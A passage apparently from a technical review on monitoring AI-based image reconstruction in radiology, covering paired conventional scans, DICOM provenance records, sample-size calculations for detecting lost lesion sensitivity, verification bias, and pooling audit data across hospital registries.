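MRI is harder to check, because a conventional reconstruction of a heavily accelerated scan can be too noisy to be useful. A separate conventional scan is a better check, but it uses up the time the network saved. In the Bern case, the fast series saved 60 seconds and the conventional one took 183. Scanning one patient in ten both ways would add about 18 seconds per patient on average, leaving roughly 70% of the saving. Staff should choose those patients at random, since picking only calm, cooperative ones would leave out the scans most likely to go wrong.

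In periodic double reading, a second radiologist reads a random sample of cases from the conventional images without seeing the first report. The two radiologists then check any differences between their reports against both sets of images. Bosbach and colleagues also suggest review by an independent AI tool. This would be cheaper, but the tool would have to run on the conventional images as well, because it cannot find a lesion that is missing from the network's image.

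Delfino and colleagues say that radiologists need to know when AI has reconstructed or enhanced an image to interpret it accurately. Medical images in the standard DICOM format include a header with fields for the software version, the reconstruction filter and any later processing. Manufacturers fill in these fields differently, and Bosbach and colleagues noted in 2024 that there were no standards yet for documenting such changes to an image's content.

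A single "AI" label on a scan may no longer be enough. In April 2026 the FDA cleared SwiftMR, an MRI enhancement program, for use with scanner manufacturers' own deep learning reconstruction (Hall, 2026, *AI-Powered MRI Software Gets Expanded FDA Clearance*). Two networks from different companies may therefore process the same scan, and the second could sharpen an error made by the first. The image header, or failing that the hospital's database, should list each program in the order it was applied, with its version and strength setting. If one of the companies later issued a recall, the hospital could find the affected patients quickly instead of searching through years of scans.

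Departments can also track how often radiologists call patients back for more tests, and how often a biopsy or an operation finds nothing. A rise after a network is installed would suggest false findings. In a hip clinic, for example, surgeons might open joints and find healthy cartilage where the MRI report described damage. If the network erased lesions, callbacks and biopsies would fall, which a manager might see as greater efficiency. The department should therefore investigate a change in either direction and record cancers that turn up soon after a clear scan.

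### How many lesions one hospital needs

Suppose a hospital's radiologists find 95% of liver lesions on CT and the hospital wants to notice if this sensitivity falls to 90% after it installs a network. It needs confirmed lesions, meaning lesions that another source such as a liver MRI has shown to be real. If the hospital already knows its starting sensitivity, the number required is approximately

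n = (1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)))² ÷ (p₀ − p₁)²

where p₀ is the old sensitivity and p₁ the new one. As in the formula for the size of a trial, 1.645 and 0.842 set the two risks, here a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of noticing a real fall. With 0.95 and 0.90, the calculation is

(1.645 × 0.218 + 0.842 × 0.300)² ÷ 0.05² ≈ 150 lesions

Among 150 lesions, radiologists would miss seven or eight on average at the old sensitivity and 15 at the new one. The hospital could investigate if they missed 13 or more. This rule would raise a false alarm about 4% of the time and detect the real fall about 75% of the time, slightly less often than the formula predicts because misses come in whole numbers.

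Few hospitals know their starting sensitivity precisely. A hospital that has to measure it needs about 340 confirmed lesions from before the network was introduced and another 340 from afterwards. Detecting a fall from 80% to 75%, which is more realistic for very small lesions, takes about 420 lesions even if the hospital knows the old figure exactly.

Suppose again that a hospital does 3,000 abdominal CT scans a year and finds small liver lesions in 5% of them, or 150 patients. If one in five of those patients also has a liver MRI within a month, the hospital can confirm lesions in 30 patients a year. At one lesion per patient, it would need five years to collect 150 lesions and more than 11 years to collect 340. Counting every lesion would speed this up only partly, because lesions in the same patient are not independent. By then, the manufacturer would probably have replaced the software.

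The confirmed cases would also be a biased sample, because doctors often order a liver MRI after seeing something suspicious on the CT scan. If the network has erased a patient's only metastasis, the CT looks normal, nobody orders the MRI, and the missed lesion is never counted. Measured sensitivity could stay at 95% while true sensitivity fell. To avoid this, the hospital should count only the even smaller group of patients who would have had an MRI whatever the CT showed, such as those whose surgeons always request one before a liver operation.

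A hospital working alone cannot detect a modest fall in sensitivity soon enough to be useful. It could notice a large fall, such as from 95% to 80%, within a few dozen confirmed lesions.

Hospitals can check for erased lesions much more efficiently by comparing each network image with a conventional image from the same scan. If the network erased 5% of the lesions visible on conventional images, a radiologist who checked 59 such lesions on both would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing from the network image. The check requires no MRI or biopsy because it tests only whether the network removed lesions visible on the conventional image. The hospital in the example could finish it in about five months.

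If the hospital has also cut the radiation dose, the paired check cannot reveal lesions that the low-dose scan failed to capture, because they will be missing from both images. This is a serious limitation, since Njølstad's liver study suggests that lower doses cause more losses than the networks do. A hospital can partly address it by keeping its old dose when it installs the software, then lowering the dose in steps and checking faint objects in a phantom at each step. For patients whose treatment depends on finding very small metastases, it should stop well short of the manufacturer's maximum claimed dose reduction.

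### Pooling results between hospitals

If twenty hospitals like the one in the example pooled their confirmed lesions, they would collect 150 in three months. They would have to use the same version of the same network at similar doses, because otherwise averaging could hide a fault in one product.

Two ACR registries that might help with monitoring are poorly suited to detecting lesions erased by reconstruction software. Hospitals use the Dose Index Registry to compare their CT doses with those of other centres. The Assess-AI registry collects the results of AI tools alongside radiologists' reports. This works for a program that flags brain haemorrhages, because its results can be checked against the reports. But when a network reconstructs the image, the radiologist's report is based on that image, so the report and the image would agree even when both were wrong.

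The dose registry could still identify hospitals at higher risk. A centre whose average liver CT dose halves in the month it installs a network is relying heavily on the software, and would be a sensible place to start checking. To detect erased lesions, a registry would need a few more items for each audited scan: the network and its version, the dose or acceleration factor, the patient's size, and the number of lesions seen on the conventional image and on the network's image. Image headers could supply most of the first three items if manufacturers filled them in consistently. Radiologists would have to count the lesions, but even a small department could manage this at 59 lesions per audit.
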